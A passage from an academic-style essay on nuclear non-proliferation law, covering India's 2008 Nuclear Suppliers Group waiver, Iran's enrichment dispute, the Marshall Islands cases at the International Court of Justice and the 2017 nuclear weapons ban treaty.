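- to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for its civilian facilities
- not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries without it
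- to control its own nuclear exports and follow the group's guidelines
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work toward a treaty against producing material for weapons

In return, members of the group could sell India nuclear equipment, material and technology for use in inspected civilian facilities, without requiring it to open its other facilities to inspection. Enrichment and reprocessing exports remained under the group's special restrictions. If any member thought circumstances required it, all members had to meet and consult. They could then decide to stop selling, but under the text even a new Indian nuclear test would not automatically end sales.

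India can buy reactors and fuel even though it decides which of its facilities are civilian and keeps the others closed to inspectors. Non-nuclear members of the NPT accepted much stricter terms for the same trade.

The best argument for the waiver was that the old policy had failed. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told the Senate in *The U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2006) that isolating India had not affected its development of nuclear weapons. The United States had raised the idea of capping India's arsenal, but India would not accept a cap that left out China and Pakistan. On this view, the practical choice was whether to inspect more of India's facilities or fewer. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, supported the deal. Rice also expected it to provide cleaner energy for India and several thousand jobs for Americans.

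WILPF, a women's peace organization founded in 1915, considered the waiver a violation of the NPT and condemned American pressure on six governments that had openly opposed it. The legal charge is arguable because Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make nuclear weapons "in any way", and imported fuel could free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Rice denied that anything supplied under the deal would add to India's military stockpile, which is true of the imported fuel itself but does not address the domestic uranium it could free.

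The waiver is easier to criticize under the 1995 bargain that extended the NPT indefinitely. The accompanying statement of principles called for new nuclear supplies to go to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they accepted full-scope safeguards and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The statement was not legally binding, but the NPT's members had agreed to it together. In 2008, 45 supplier states set it aside for India, which had never joined the treaty. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the reluctant governments, while Brazil and South Africa went along with the consensus, so the dispute did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones.

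*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) welcomed the end of India's isolation and of the "technology denial regime". India has since asked to join the group, but its bids have failed because it is not a member of the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2011 the group made NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, though the Indian government told parliament that the 2008 exemption still gave India a special status.

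India thus has an intermediate rank that no treaty defines. It has nuclear weapons and access to civilian nuclear trade, but it is not a recognized nuclear-weapon state and has no vote on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Although the NPT's definition makes its two classes of states look fixed, India improved its position without an amendment because the United States, the most powerful state, wanted it to and persuaded the others.

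### Iran's claim to enrich uranium

Iran signed the NPT on the day it opened for signature in 1968. Its ruler, the Shah, was then an American ally, and by 1974 the United States was discussing selling him nuclear reactors. After the 1979 revolution, the United States tried to stop other countries from supplying Iran's nuclear program.

In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because no nuclear material had entered it. But inspectors then discovered that Iran had hidden nuclear material, enrichment experiments and some plutonium work for up to eighteen years, which clearly broke its inspection agreement. In September 2005, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one. Twelve members abstained, including Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa. In February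 2006, the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Brazil and Egypt supported that decision, and India voted against Iran both times.

In July 2006, the Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions that December and expanded them in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

Iran relied on Article IV of the NPT, which recognizes the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The article does not mention enrichment, and the United States denied that it gave Iran a right to enrich. Iran could point out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil enriched uranium as non-nuclear-weapon states. It also had a fair textual argument, since Article IV makes the right conditional on compliance with Articles I and II but does not mention Article III, which covers inspections. Its opponents could answer that inspections are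 how a state shows it is complying with Article II, and that the parties had added Article III to these conditions in their 1995 statement of principles.

This argument stopped being decisive in 2006. Under the UN Charter, binding Council decisions prevail over other treaties, so enrichment could be illegal even if Iran was right about Article IV. The Council's suspicions also had a basis. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated program of work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some of this work continued after 2003, but the agency found no credible sign of it after 2009.

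The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers let Iran continue enriching uranium within strict limits. For fifteen years it could enrich only to 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power reactors, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. Prasad, in *The NPT in the Third Nuclear Age*, calls the verification system more intrusive than any before it. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions and a promise that the six powers would eventually treat its program like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state. Iraq had never received such a clear route back to ordinary status.

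The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

The agreement also had a procedure for restoring UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. In 2020 the United States tried to use this procedure after leaving the agreement, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected its right to do so, showing that other members could stop a great power from using a privilege it had given up.

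Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, succeeded in restoring the sanctions in 2025. In June the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The three governments started the procedure on 28 August, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China joined Iran in calling this invalid. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. Somalia and Sierra Leone were among the members that voted against it.

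In the 2015 agreement, Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons. At the NPT conference in May 2026, it refused to accept almost the same commitment. Iran had made the 2015 pledge itself, in exchange for sanctions relief. The 2026 draft singled Iran out in a document about every member's duties and offered it nothing in return.

QOSHE's opinion article *Why is Iran being singled out while others escape scrutiny* (March 2026) calls such treatment "nuclear apartheid" and denies that Iran faces sanctions for anything it has done. The findings of 2005 and 2025 contradict that denial. But the phrase "nuclear apartheid" arguably fits Iran's official position better than India's in 1998, because Trivedi's original complaint was about access to peaceful technology, which Iran says it wants.

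### Judging by actor or by action

In her 2006 testimony, Rice rejected any comparison between India and Iran. She said Iran was violating its obligations to the IAEA while India was taking on new ones. She added that Iran was a closed, undemocratic society, while India was a democracy that was increasingly helping to curb Iran's nuclear ambitions. Earlier she had praised India's common values with the United States and called it a natural partner. Her case therefore relied on the two countries' conduct, their systems of government, and their alignment with the United States.

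Ranganathan, an international lawyer at Cambridge, cites this testimony in *Nuclear Weapons and the Court* as an example of a change that the United States led in the 2000s. Policy came to focus more on who was acting than on what they did, and governments relied more on informal networks such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group than on the NPT's rules and IAEA verification. She accepts that this sometimes made creative diplomacy possible, but argues that it also encouraged governments to treat states differently depending on whether they were friends or enemies. The United States played down India's record on the ground that India was a responsible ally and not a rogue state.

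Rice's testimony is good evidence for this because she gave her reasons openly, but it is weaker evidence that the practice was new. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger had tolerated Israel's nuclear program but tried to curb Pakistan's in the mid-1970s. In the 2000s, what officials were willing to defend in public probably changed more than what they did.

India could also align with the United States without following it on everything. Agence France-Presse's *US Concerned Over India-Iran Ties Says Rice* (2006) reported that Rice would not ask India to cut its links with Iran in return for nuclear trade. Still, the law that Congress passed later that year made it American policy to seek India's help in isolating Iran, and a country's attitude to Iran had become part of whether it counted as responsible.

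A strong legal reply to the charge of discrimination is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. India refused to join the NPT, so it owed the treaty's members nothing under Article II, whereas Iran joined and then hid nuclear material from the inspectors it had agreed to admit. A court would treat these as different cases whatever it thought of the two governments, as formal equality requires. E-International Relations' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Imperialist Dynamics in International Law* blurs this difference by presenting India and Iran as both failing to comply with the same regime. Prasad more carefully notes that the states outside the treaty are not strictly in breach of it, but that their partial acceptance makes the treaty look discriminatory to many states that joined.

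The legal reply explains why nobody could punish India for violating the NPT, but not why the suppliers rewarded it. By staying out, India kept its bomb, and from 2008 it also got most of the civilian nuclear trade that other countries had obtained by promising never to build one. Refusing the treaty worked out better than joining it, at least for a country large enough to wait 34 years for that trade.

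Treaty status also cannot explain why India alone received a waiver, since Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT either. Pakistan's conduct explains much of why it did not get one, because its leading nuclear scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Conduct does not explain why Israel, a close American ally, did not get one. India's size was probably decisive. Rice described India as a rising power that could stabilize Asia and a large new market for American reactor companies.

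South Korea is a useful comparison with Iran because both had joined the treaty. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 percent. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. There was good reason to be lenient, since the experiments were small and South Korea disclosed them itself and cooperated with the investigation, while Iran had hidden a much larger effort for much longer. But South Korea was also an American ally, and the board has never set out a standard that would show how much this mattered. A published rule on when a breach amounts to non-compliance would help the IAEA show that it was judging states by their actions.

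Simpson's idea of anti-pluralism, in which outlaw states lose rights partly because of their character, helps to describe both cases. Iran's breaches were real, but American officials repeatedly connected them to its form of government, as they had done with Iraq. The same habit helped India, which gained benefits partly because of its character.

### Equality or status?

Hamidi argues that talk of nuclear apartheid was about status more than justice, but she considers nuclear apartheid very real, citing a long history of treating non-Western states as unfit to have the bomb. Like India, Pakistan used the phrase while seeking a higher rank. It cited nuclear apartheid as its reason for staying outside the NPT while seeking recognition as a nuclear-weapon state.

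She also draws on the historian George Perkovich, who found that toward the end of the NPT negotiations, Indian debate shifted from whether India should build nuclear weapons to whether it should sign away its right to build them. This moved the discussion from India's own plans to the fairness of other countries' plans. The treaty thus let India think of itself as peaceful while its nuclear program continued.

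India's defenders can point to its long record of disarmament proposals. India called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954 and proposed a phased plan for eliminating all nuclear weapons in 1988. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) repeated that goal while the suppliers were meeting in Vienna. These proposals may have been sincere, but they required little of India as long as the five nuclear-weapon states refused them.

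The waiver was a better test because India could finally get something it wanted. It accepted an exemption for itself and promised to follow the rules of a group it had long criticized. If India joins that group, it will be able to use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out. Few governments would have refused such an offer, but the outcome supports Hamidi's view that India mainly wanted a better place in the hierarchy.

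India's acceptance of an exemption in 2008 does not make its earlier complaint of nuclear apartheid false. A government can describe an unfair rule accurately and then stop complaining once it gets an exception. Nigeria and Indonesia would have the same grievance against the NPT even if India had never raised it, and since 2008 they can also object to India's exemption.

### TWAIL, the state and violence

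TWAIL scholars should be able to explain whose interests a complaint like India's serves, but Naz Modirzadeh, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that they can. She agrees with their basic diagnosis of international law but argued in 2023 that the movement had not turned that diagnosis into political aims or legal tools. An adviser to a Middle Eastern government told her that he already knew international law was a means of controlling countries like his. He wanted to know what to do about it and found TWAIL useless for that.

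One cause Modirzadeh identifies is ambivalence about the Third World state. TWAIL I championed it, while many later scholars criticize it in the name of Third World peoples and social movements. She accepts criticism of governments, but objects that TWAIL has not explained when its members should work through the state or named anything to replace it, even though states still make treaties and sit in international bodies.

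A lawyer who defends Third World states would have trouble choosing a side when India votes to report Iran to the Security Council. One who defends Third World peoples has to ask whether Indians became safer after the 1998 nuclear tests, and whether Iranians gained anything from an enrichment program that brought them years of sanctions. These questions could lead the lawyer to oppose both the sanctions and the enrichment program, but no foreign ministry is likely to present that position.

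Anghie and B. S. Chimni had answered in 2004 that supporting the Third World state sometimes advances its people's interests and criticizing it sometimes does, and that lawyers should judge rules by people's actual experience. Applied to Iran, this principle would let someone defend equal access to peaceful technology without defending the government's concealment. The principle is reasonable, but it does not settle who speaks for those people or what to do when they disagree. Modirzadeh presses this point because much of the movement's work comes from scholars at universities in the Global North.

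Modirzadeh also criticizes TWAIL for having no theory of legitimate political violence. Mainstream international lawyers write at length about when states may use force, including for humanitarian intervention and self-defense. TWAIL scholars criticize those arguments but rarely explain when, if ever, people resisting domination may use force. Modirzadeh finds this odd in a movement that honors anti-colonial leaders who took up arms. She does not recommend violence, and she accepts that TWAIL scholars might choose pacifism, but she thinks they should then argue for it.

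Her examples are armed movements, but the gap matters for nuclear weapons too. A critic who shows that the NPT is unequal could conclude either that more states may have the bomb or that none should, since both are compatible with the principle of equality. To choose between them, the critic needs a view on whether a weaker country may threaten mass killing to protect itself from a stronger one, a right Jaswant Singh claimed for India.

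Chimni has called on international lawyers to criticize all forms of violence, domestic and international. Someone who accepts that has to reject India's arsenal along with America's, but can still object to the way the law ranks them. Modirzadeh found no sign that TWAIL as a whole had adopted Chimni's position. An Indian government with two nuclear-armed neighbors would also be hard to persuade, unless someone could explain how India would be protected without the bomb.

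## The Marshall Islands lawsuits and the nuclear ban treaty

India dealt with the nuclear hierarchy by building a bomb and then winning an exception for itself. States that neither had nor wanted the bomb have tried to use law against the hierarchy. In the 1990s they asked the International Court of Justice whether anyone could lawfully use nuclear weapons. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, one of the smallest of these states, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states there. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for every state that joins.

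### The 1996 advisory opinion

On 15 December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". Peace groups and non-aligned governments had campaigned for the request, hoping to revive disarmament. It passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The World Health Organization had already sent the Court a similar question, but the judges declined to answer it, reasoning that the organization's job was to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, whether or not using them was legal.

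Advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry great weight as statements of the law. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice advised the Assembly that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, which forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians and soldiers. But the Court could not "conclude definitively" whether such use or threat would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, carried it with his casting vote.

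The seven opponents disagreed with one another. Stephen Schwebel of the United States thought some uses could be lawful. Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka, Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana and Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone objected for the opposite reason, and they also voted against the finding that the law contained no comprehensive ban.

Weeramantry held in his dissent that using nuclear weapons was illegal in all circumstances. He drew on Hindu, Buddhist, Islamic and African traditions to show that limits on warfare were not a European invention. He also argued that international law could not have one rule for the powerful and another for everyone else. This is a strong objection to the majority's answer, since only a state with nuclear weapons could use the exception the Court left open.

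Although the Assembly had not asked about disarmament, the judges unanimously found a duty to pursue negotiations, as Article VI of the NPT requires, and also to "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to complete nuclear disarmament. Judges from all five recognized nuclear-weapon states joined this finding. Bedjaoui added in a separate declaration that the duty had become customary law, which would extend it to countries outside the NPT, such as India and Pakistan. Non-nuclear states did not get a clear ban on use, but they got a stronger reading of the disarmament promise, the one that mattered most to them.

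### Nine applications and three cases

The Marshall Islands is a country of about 40,000 people on low coral atolls in the Pacific. Germany ruled it from the 1880s, and Japan took over after the First World War under a League of Nations mandate. In 1947 the Security Council made it part of a UN trust territory administered by the United States, which promised to protect the inhabitants' health and land. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958, 65 of them after it became trustee. Islanders petitioned the UN in 1954 to stop the tests, but the testing continued for another four years.

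The trusteeship ended in 1990. The Marshall Islands joined the NPT in January 1995, eleven weeks before the extension conference opened.

On 24 April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed applications against the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It asked the Court to declare that these states had broken the duty to negotiate disarmament and, in the British case, to order Britain to start complying within a year. It did not ask for compensation.

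The Court can decide a case only against a state that has accepted its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had done so through general declarations. The Marshall Islands invited the other six states to accept jurisdiction for its case against them, and none did. The United States, which had carried out the tests, therefore did not have to defend a case, and Britain was the only recognized nuclear-weapon state before the Court. Since India and Pakistan had not joined the NPT, the claims against them depended on Bedjaoui's view that the duty was also customary law.

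On 5 October 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed all three cases, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the judges split eight to eight on this point, and President Ronny Abraham of France broke the tie in Britain's favor. They then voted nine to seven not to proceed. The extra vote came from Peter Tomka of Slovakia, who thought there was a dispute but had other reasons for stopping.

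A tie settled only the British case, although some accounts, including Anghie's, read as if it had settled all three. The International Court of Justice upheld India's objection by nine votes to seven, and McNair Chambers, a barristers' chambers, gives the same count for Pakistan's. The counts differed because Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia found a dispute with Britain but none with India or Pakistan, since those two had consistently supported disarmament negotiations. As Ranganathan points out, his reasoning confuses sympathy for disarmament with the question before the Court, which was whether a state had a duty to negotiate and had broken it.

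### The new "awareness" requirement

The Court's older cases define a dispute as a disagreement on a point of law or fact, in which one side positively opposes the other's claim. In 2016 the majority added a requirement that the respondent was "aware, or could not have been unaware" of that opposition before the case began.

The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a statement it had made in February 2014 at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. It had said there that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfill their legal obligations. The majority of the International Court of Justice answered that Britain had not attended, that the conference was not specifically about negotiations, and that the statement did not identify what Britain had done wrong. India had attended, but the Court reached the same conclusion in its case because the statement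 had not described India's conduct either.

The Court found that votes in the General Assembly did not establish a dispute. In 2013 the Marshall Islands had voted for a resolution demanding urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, and Britain had voted against it. But the Court said such resolutions contain many different propositions, so a state's vote on the whole does not show its position on each one. The lawsuit itself could not establish a dispute either, because the dispute had to exist before the Marshall Islands sued.

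The majority's concern about fairness was reasonable, since a government should have a chance to respond to an accusation before it has to defend itself in court. The Marshall Islands admitted that it had never raised the matter directly with Britain, although senior British officials had visited the country. But the Court also repeated its settled view that an applicant need not give notice of its claim or make a formal protest. It is hard to see how an applicant could be sure of meeting the awareness requirement without doing one or the other.

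The majority also had little support in precedent. Proulx notes in *The Marshall Islands Judgments and Multilateral Disputes at the World Court* that it relied on only two decisions, from 2011 and 2016. The 2011 case concerned a treaty clause with its own preconditions for going to court. The Court delivered the 2016 decision on 17 March, the day after hearings in the British case ended. The Marshall Islands therefore could not have known about it when it filed or argued its claim, and Proulx remarks that neither party knew of the awareness criterion. In a 1962 case about South West Africa, now Namibia, the Court had accepted that a dispute could develop through debate in an international body.

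### Four explanations of the dismissal

Scholars who criticized the judgments in a 2017 symposium gave rather different explanations of them.

Anghie (2017), in *Politic, Cautious, and Meticulous*, says the world is governed by an "empire of nuclear weapons". He cites US Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote that a conqueror's courts cannot deny a title gained by conquest. By analogy, a UN court cannot question the weapons of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Anghie connects this order with the summer of 1945, when governments signed the UN Charter and the agreement to hold the Nuremberg trials, both within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

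The chronology is a problem for this argument. The five powers got their permanent seats in June 1945 as victors and great powers, before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon, and China did not test one until 1964. Anghie also worries that his own account may be too deterministic, because the dissenting opinions suggest that the case could have gone the other way.

Andrea Bianchi starts from that possibility. He thinks the judges could choose between legally plausible answers, and that their choice reveals a structural bias, a settled institutional preference for some outcomes. He does not suspect a conspiracy. Most of the judges had been diplomats or legal advisers to governments, and he thinks this background teaches people to take the existing distribution of power for granted. His account is more plausible than the claim that an empire controls its courts, but it does not explain why the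 judges split. Bedjaoui, Tomka and Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco had also been diplomats, and all three found that a dispute with Britain existed.

Galindo's *On Form, Substance, and Equality Between States* focuses more on procedure. The Court said that whether a dispute existed was a matter of substance, but its test depended on whether the applicant had complained in the right way. Galindo, a legal adviser to Brazil's foreign ministry, argues that such requirements fall hardest on weaker states, many of which use the General Assembly as their main or only forum for stating legal positions. If their votes there count for little without a detailed explanation, they lose much of their evidence of a dispute. He wants the Court to put more of the burden of proof on nuclear powers and to consider allowing any state to sue on behalf of the international community. He is also surprised that TWAIL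 scholars have not paid more attention to the Court's procedure.

Galindo is right that a rule that is the same for everyone can still burden some states more. But a diplomatic letter to London would have taken very little effort, and the Marshall Islands had a large team of experienced lawyers. Its main difficulty was that nobody could have known in 2014 that the letter was necessary.

In Ranganathan's view, the Court has long avoided nuclear cases. In 1974 it declined to rule on French atmospheric tests in the Pacific after France announced that it would stop them. When New Zealand returned in 1995 to challenge underground tests, the Court said that its earlier decision had concerned only atmospheric ones. In 1996 it declined to answer the World Health Organization's question. Ranganathan treats the General Assembly's case as an exception, in which the judges accepted a role in disarmament,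 and thinks they abandoned that role in 2016. Even though the Court did not rule on the French atmospheric tests, a delegate from Vanuatu credited the 1974 lawsuits with helping to end such testing in the Pacific.

A later case partly tests these explanations. In 2022 the Court allowed Gambia to sue Myanmar over alleged genocide against the Rohingya, although Gambia had not suffered the harm. Gambia had sent Myanmar a diplomatic note a month before suing, and the Court found that a dispute existed even though Myanmar had never replied. A small state that knows about the awareness requirement can therefore meet it fairly easily, and it can sometimes sue in the common interest, as Galindo hoped. The result is consistent with Ranganathan's view that the Court is especially cautious about nuclear weapons. But Myanmar is also not a great power, so the case cannot show whether the judges were cautious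 in 2016 because of the weapons or because of the power of the states involved.

### The judges' nationality

Six of the sixteen judges in the British case came from nuclear-armed states (Britain, China, France, India, Russia and the United States), and all six voted for Britain. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, the other two judges on that side came from Japan and Italy, which both rely on American nuclear protection. If the sixteen judges had split at random into two groups of eight, the chance of all six being on Britain's side would have been about 1 in 286.

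Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the judges' loyalty to their own governments is not the only other one. The Chinese judge also voted for India, which is not a close ally of China. Judges from large powers may share a narrow view of the Court's jurisdiction because their governments are often reluctant to appear before it. Alliance with the United States does not predict the votes well either, since the judges from Australia and Slovakia both found that a dispute with Britain existed. In the Court's 1996 advisory opinion, the judges from China and Russia supported the paragraph that called most uses of nuclear weapons unlawful, while those from Britain, France and the United States opposed it. All five accepted the duty to disarm, but that opinion was not binding, and a judgment against Britain would have been.

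The Court's rules rest on the assumption that a judge's nationality matters. A party with no judge of its own nationality on the bench may appoint one for the case, and the Marshall Islands chose Bedjaoui. Formal equality before the Court thus gave a tiny state one judge of its choosing to match Britain's one national. Without Bedjaoui's vote, Britain's objection would have succeeded by eight to seven. His vote produced a tie, which the president's casting vote then decided, as a casting vote had in 1996.

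### Whether the claim could have succeeded

The Court did not need to consider Britain's four other objections. Two concerned exceptions in the parties' declarations accepting jurisdiction. The other two were that the case involved the interests of absent nuclear-armed states and that a judgment would have no practical effect.

Tomka thought the absence of the other nuclear powers was decisive. Disarmament requires states to act together, and he considered it unrealistic to expect one of them to disarm alone. In his view, the Court could not fairly assess Britain's behavior in negotiations without knowing what Russia, China and the others were prepared to accept. This is the best argument for dismissing the case, and Proulx calls Tomka's discussion persuasive. Proulx thinks the Court's decision would have been better justified if it had relied on reasons of this kind, and that the Marshall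 Islands might have lost anyway.

Judge James Crawford of Australia answered that a state can break a duty to negotiate by its own conduct, whatever others do. Britain, for example, could have voted to begin negotiations without giving up any warheads. A judge could assess such a vote quite easily, but would have found it much harder to decide whether replacing aging submarines violated a duty to negotiate in good faith. The Marshall Islands might therefore have won a declaration on a narrow point, but was never likely to win an order that led to disarmament.

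Proulx suggests taking such complaints to the Security Council, where a state party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. If the dispute were with Britain alone, the other four nuclear-weapon states could still use their vetoes.

The Marshall Islands could have fixed the defect by writing to Britain and filing again. It did not, and in February 2017 Britain changed its declaration. The declaration now excludes cases about nuclear weapons unless all the other recognized nuclear-weapon states also consent and take part, and it requires six months' written notice of any claim. The first condition matters more, because China, France, Russia and the United States can each prevent a nuclear case against Britain by refusing to take part. Britain was entitled to make these changes, since acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction is voluntary. The Marshall Islands has the same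 right to refuse jurisdiction, but that right is worth much more to a state that others want to sue.

The Diplomat's *No Luck for Marshall Islands in Nuclear Disarmament Case* (2016) reported that the islands' co-agent saw some gains in the defeat, because the Court had restated the duty from its 1996 opinion and half the judges had found jurisdiction in the British case. These gains are modest, since the judgment only quoted the 1996 opinion and did not decide what the duty required.

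### A treaty with one class of member

Later in October 2016, a committee of the General Assembly voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to begin negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. Britain voted against. India and Pakistan abstained and then stayed away from the talks, although Yusuf had concluded that they had no dispute with the Marshall Islands because they supported disarmament negotiations.

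The idea had grown out of a series of conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, including the one at Nayarit. According to Ritchie's *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, diplomats and campaigners who had helped to ban cluster munitions in 2008 wanted to make nuclear weapons illegitimate in the same way. Austria, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland were among the leaders, so the movement did not begin only in the Global South.

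On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021. It forbids every party to develop, test, make, possess, transfer, station, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It has no cutoff date like the one in the NPT that puts five states in a separate class. A nuclear-armed state may join after destroying its weapons, or it may join first, take them out of service immediately and destroy them under an agreed timetable. The parties have limited that timetable to ten years, whereas Article VI of the NPT sets no deadline. Two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, and no group of states has a veto.

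The new treaty therefore meets the standard of equality that critics of the NPT demanded. In *The Global South's challenge to nuclear colonialism*, Hennaoui considers it a decolonial alternative to a regime that Southern states had no role in shaping. She is right that nuclear powers often tested their weapons on colonized or marginalized peoples, including in Algeria, Australia and the Pacific. But Hamidi's transcripts show that non-aligned governments took part in the NPT negotiations and secured its disarmament clause. Hennaoui also says that the ban treaty dismantles existing hierarchies. It does so in its text, but it has not yet changed any state's arsenal.

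By the beginning of December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were joining the treaty, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, and neither were NATO's members, Australia, Japan or South Korea. Norway had helped start the movement but stayed out because it belongs to NATO. The Marshall Islands voted for the treaty in 2017 but had not signed it by 2025. The United States, its former trustee, is responsible for its defense under an agreement between the two countries.

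### Why nuclear-armed states say the ban does not bind them

Britain, France and the United States announced on the day of the vote that they would never join. They said the treaty changed none of their legal obligations and did not contribute to customary law, which can bind states that have not signed a treaty. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement the following year.

The nuclear powers are right that the ban treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, and India took the same position toward the NPT. A new customary rule would need much wider acceptance, especially from the states it would restrict, and a state that consistently objects while the rule is forming is usually exempt. The nuclear powers can still have duties under Article VI of the NPT and the law of armed conflict, but those duties existed before the 2017 ban treaty, which does not give courts new power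 to enforce them.

Sovereign equality protects the nuclear powers here because a majority of weaker states cannot legislate for them. It did not give weaker states the same protection when the Security Council legislated for every country in Resolution 1540.

The nuclear powers also object to the policy, arguing that deterrence has helped to prevent war between great powers and that a ban does nothing about the threats that make states want these weapons. They add that the treaty has no adequate system for verifying disarmament. This last objection has some force, since the parties have left much of that system to be worked out when a nuclear-armed state joins. But it is less convincing because the nuclear powers did not attend the conference, where they could have proposed a better system.

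### Civilian technology and Southern support

Frustration over disarmament contributed to the treaty's success, but *Accommodating Nutopia* (Futter and Samuel 2023) concludes that the treaty would not have been possible without a guarantee of access to civilian nuclear technology. The preamble says that nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Many campaigners, especially in Europe, opposed nuclear power as well as nuclear weapons and found this wording baffling. In 2022 one group asked the parties to delete it, arguing that they could not eliminate the weapons while protecting the production of enriched uranium and plutonium.

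Futter and Samuel divide the treaty's supporters by what they wanted besides disarmament. Neutral countries such as Austria and Ireland feared fallout from a war between their neighbors. Algeria, Kazakhstan and several Pacific states wanted justice for people harmed by tests. These two groups were too small to provide the fifty ratifications the treaty needed to take effect. Most of the remaining support came from non-aligned states that hoped nuclear technology would help their economies. Tanzania, Vietnam, South Africa, the Philippines and Algeria all mentioned nuclear energy in their opening remarks at the 2017 conference.

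The scholar Columba Peoples calls this combination of hope for nuclear energy and fear of nuclear war "nutopia." Futter and Samuel trace it to the Bandung conference of 1955, where governments welcomed peaceful nuclear technology and called for an agency to promote it. They argue that non-aligned states have since valued access to technology more than promises of disarmament as the benefit they get for accepting limits on proliferation. Trivedi's complaint about "atomic apartheid" fits this history.

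There is strong evidence that these governments cared about nuclear energy, but it is harder to show that they would have refused to sign without the guarantee. The NPT already protected the same right, and the ban treaty would not have removed it by leaving it out. They may have worried more about new burdens. Non-aligned states have resisted wider inspections for decades, and Futter and Samuel think that stricter monitoring would also have deterred many of them from joining. The ban treaty requires non-nuclear members to keep their existing inspection agreements but does not require them to accept the IAEA's more intrusive additional protocol. Removing the distinction between the two classes of state thus weakened verification somewhat, which gives the nuclear powers another reason to criticize the treaty.

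### Law without the powerful

Ritchie calls the ban treaty an act of collective resistance to a hegemonic order. His idea of hegemony comes from the political theorist Robert Cox and is broader than Simpson's, since it includes military power and prevailing ideas as well as institutions. In both theories the consent of weaker states is important, and the treaty's parties have withdrawn some of theirs. They now say that nobody may have nuclear weapons, so they can no longer be taken to accept permanent exceptions for five states. But they have not left the NPT, which still gives those five a separate legal status.

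The treaty may also gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable. Some investment funds have stopped financing companies that make them. The treaty also gives a government that wants to give up its arsenal a legal procedure to follow, but it has had little visible effect on the nuclear powers' own policies.

The parties can do more for people already harmed by nuclear weapons. The treaty requires each party to help victims and clean up contaminated land in its own territory, and other parties in a position to help must assist it. This is a new benefit, since the NPT has no provisions for victims, but it also makes a country harmed by another country's tests responsible for much of the response.

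The ban treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the remaining countries to ratify the treaty (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). The conference ended with an agreed declaration (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026), unlike the last three NPT review conferences. Agreement was easier because no nuclear-armed state had a vote. Governments agreed to help communities harmed by testing but put off creating an international trust fund (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

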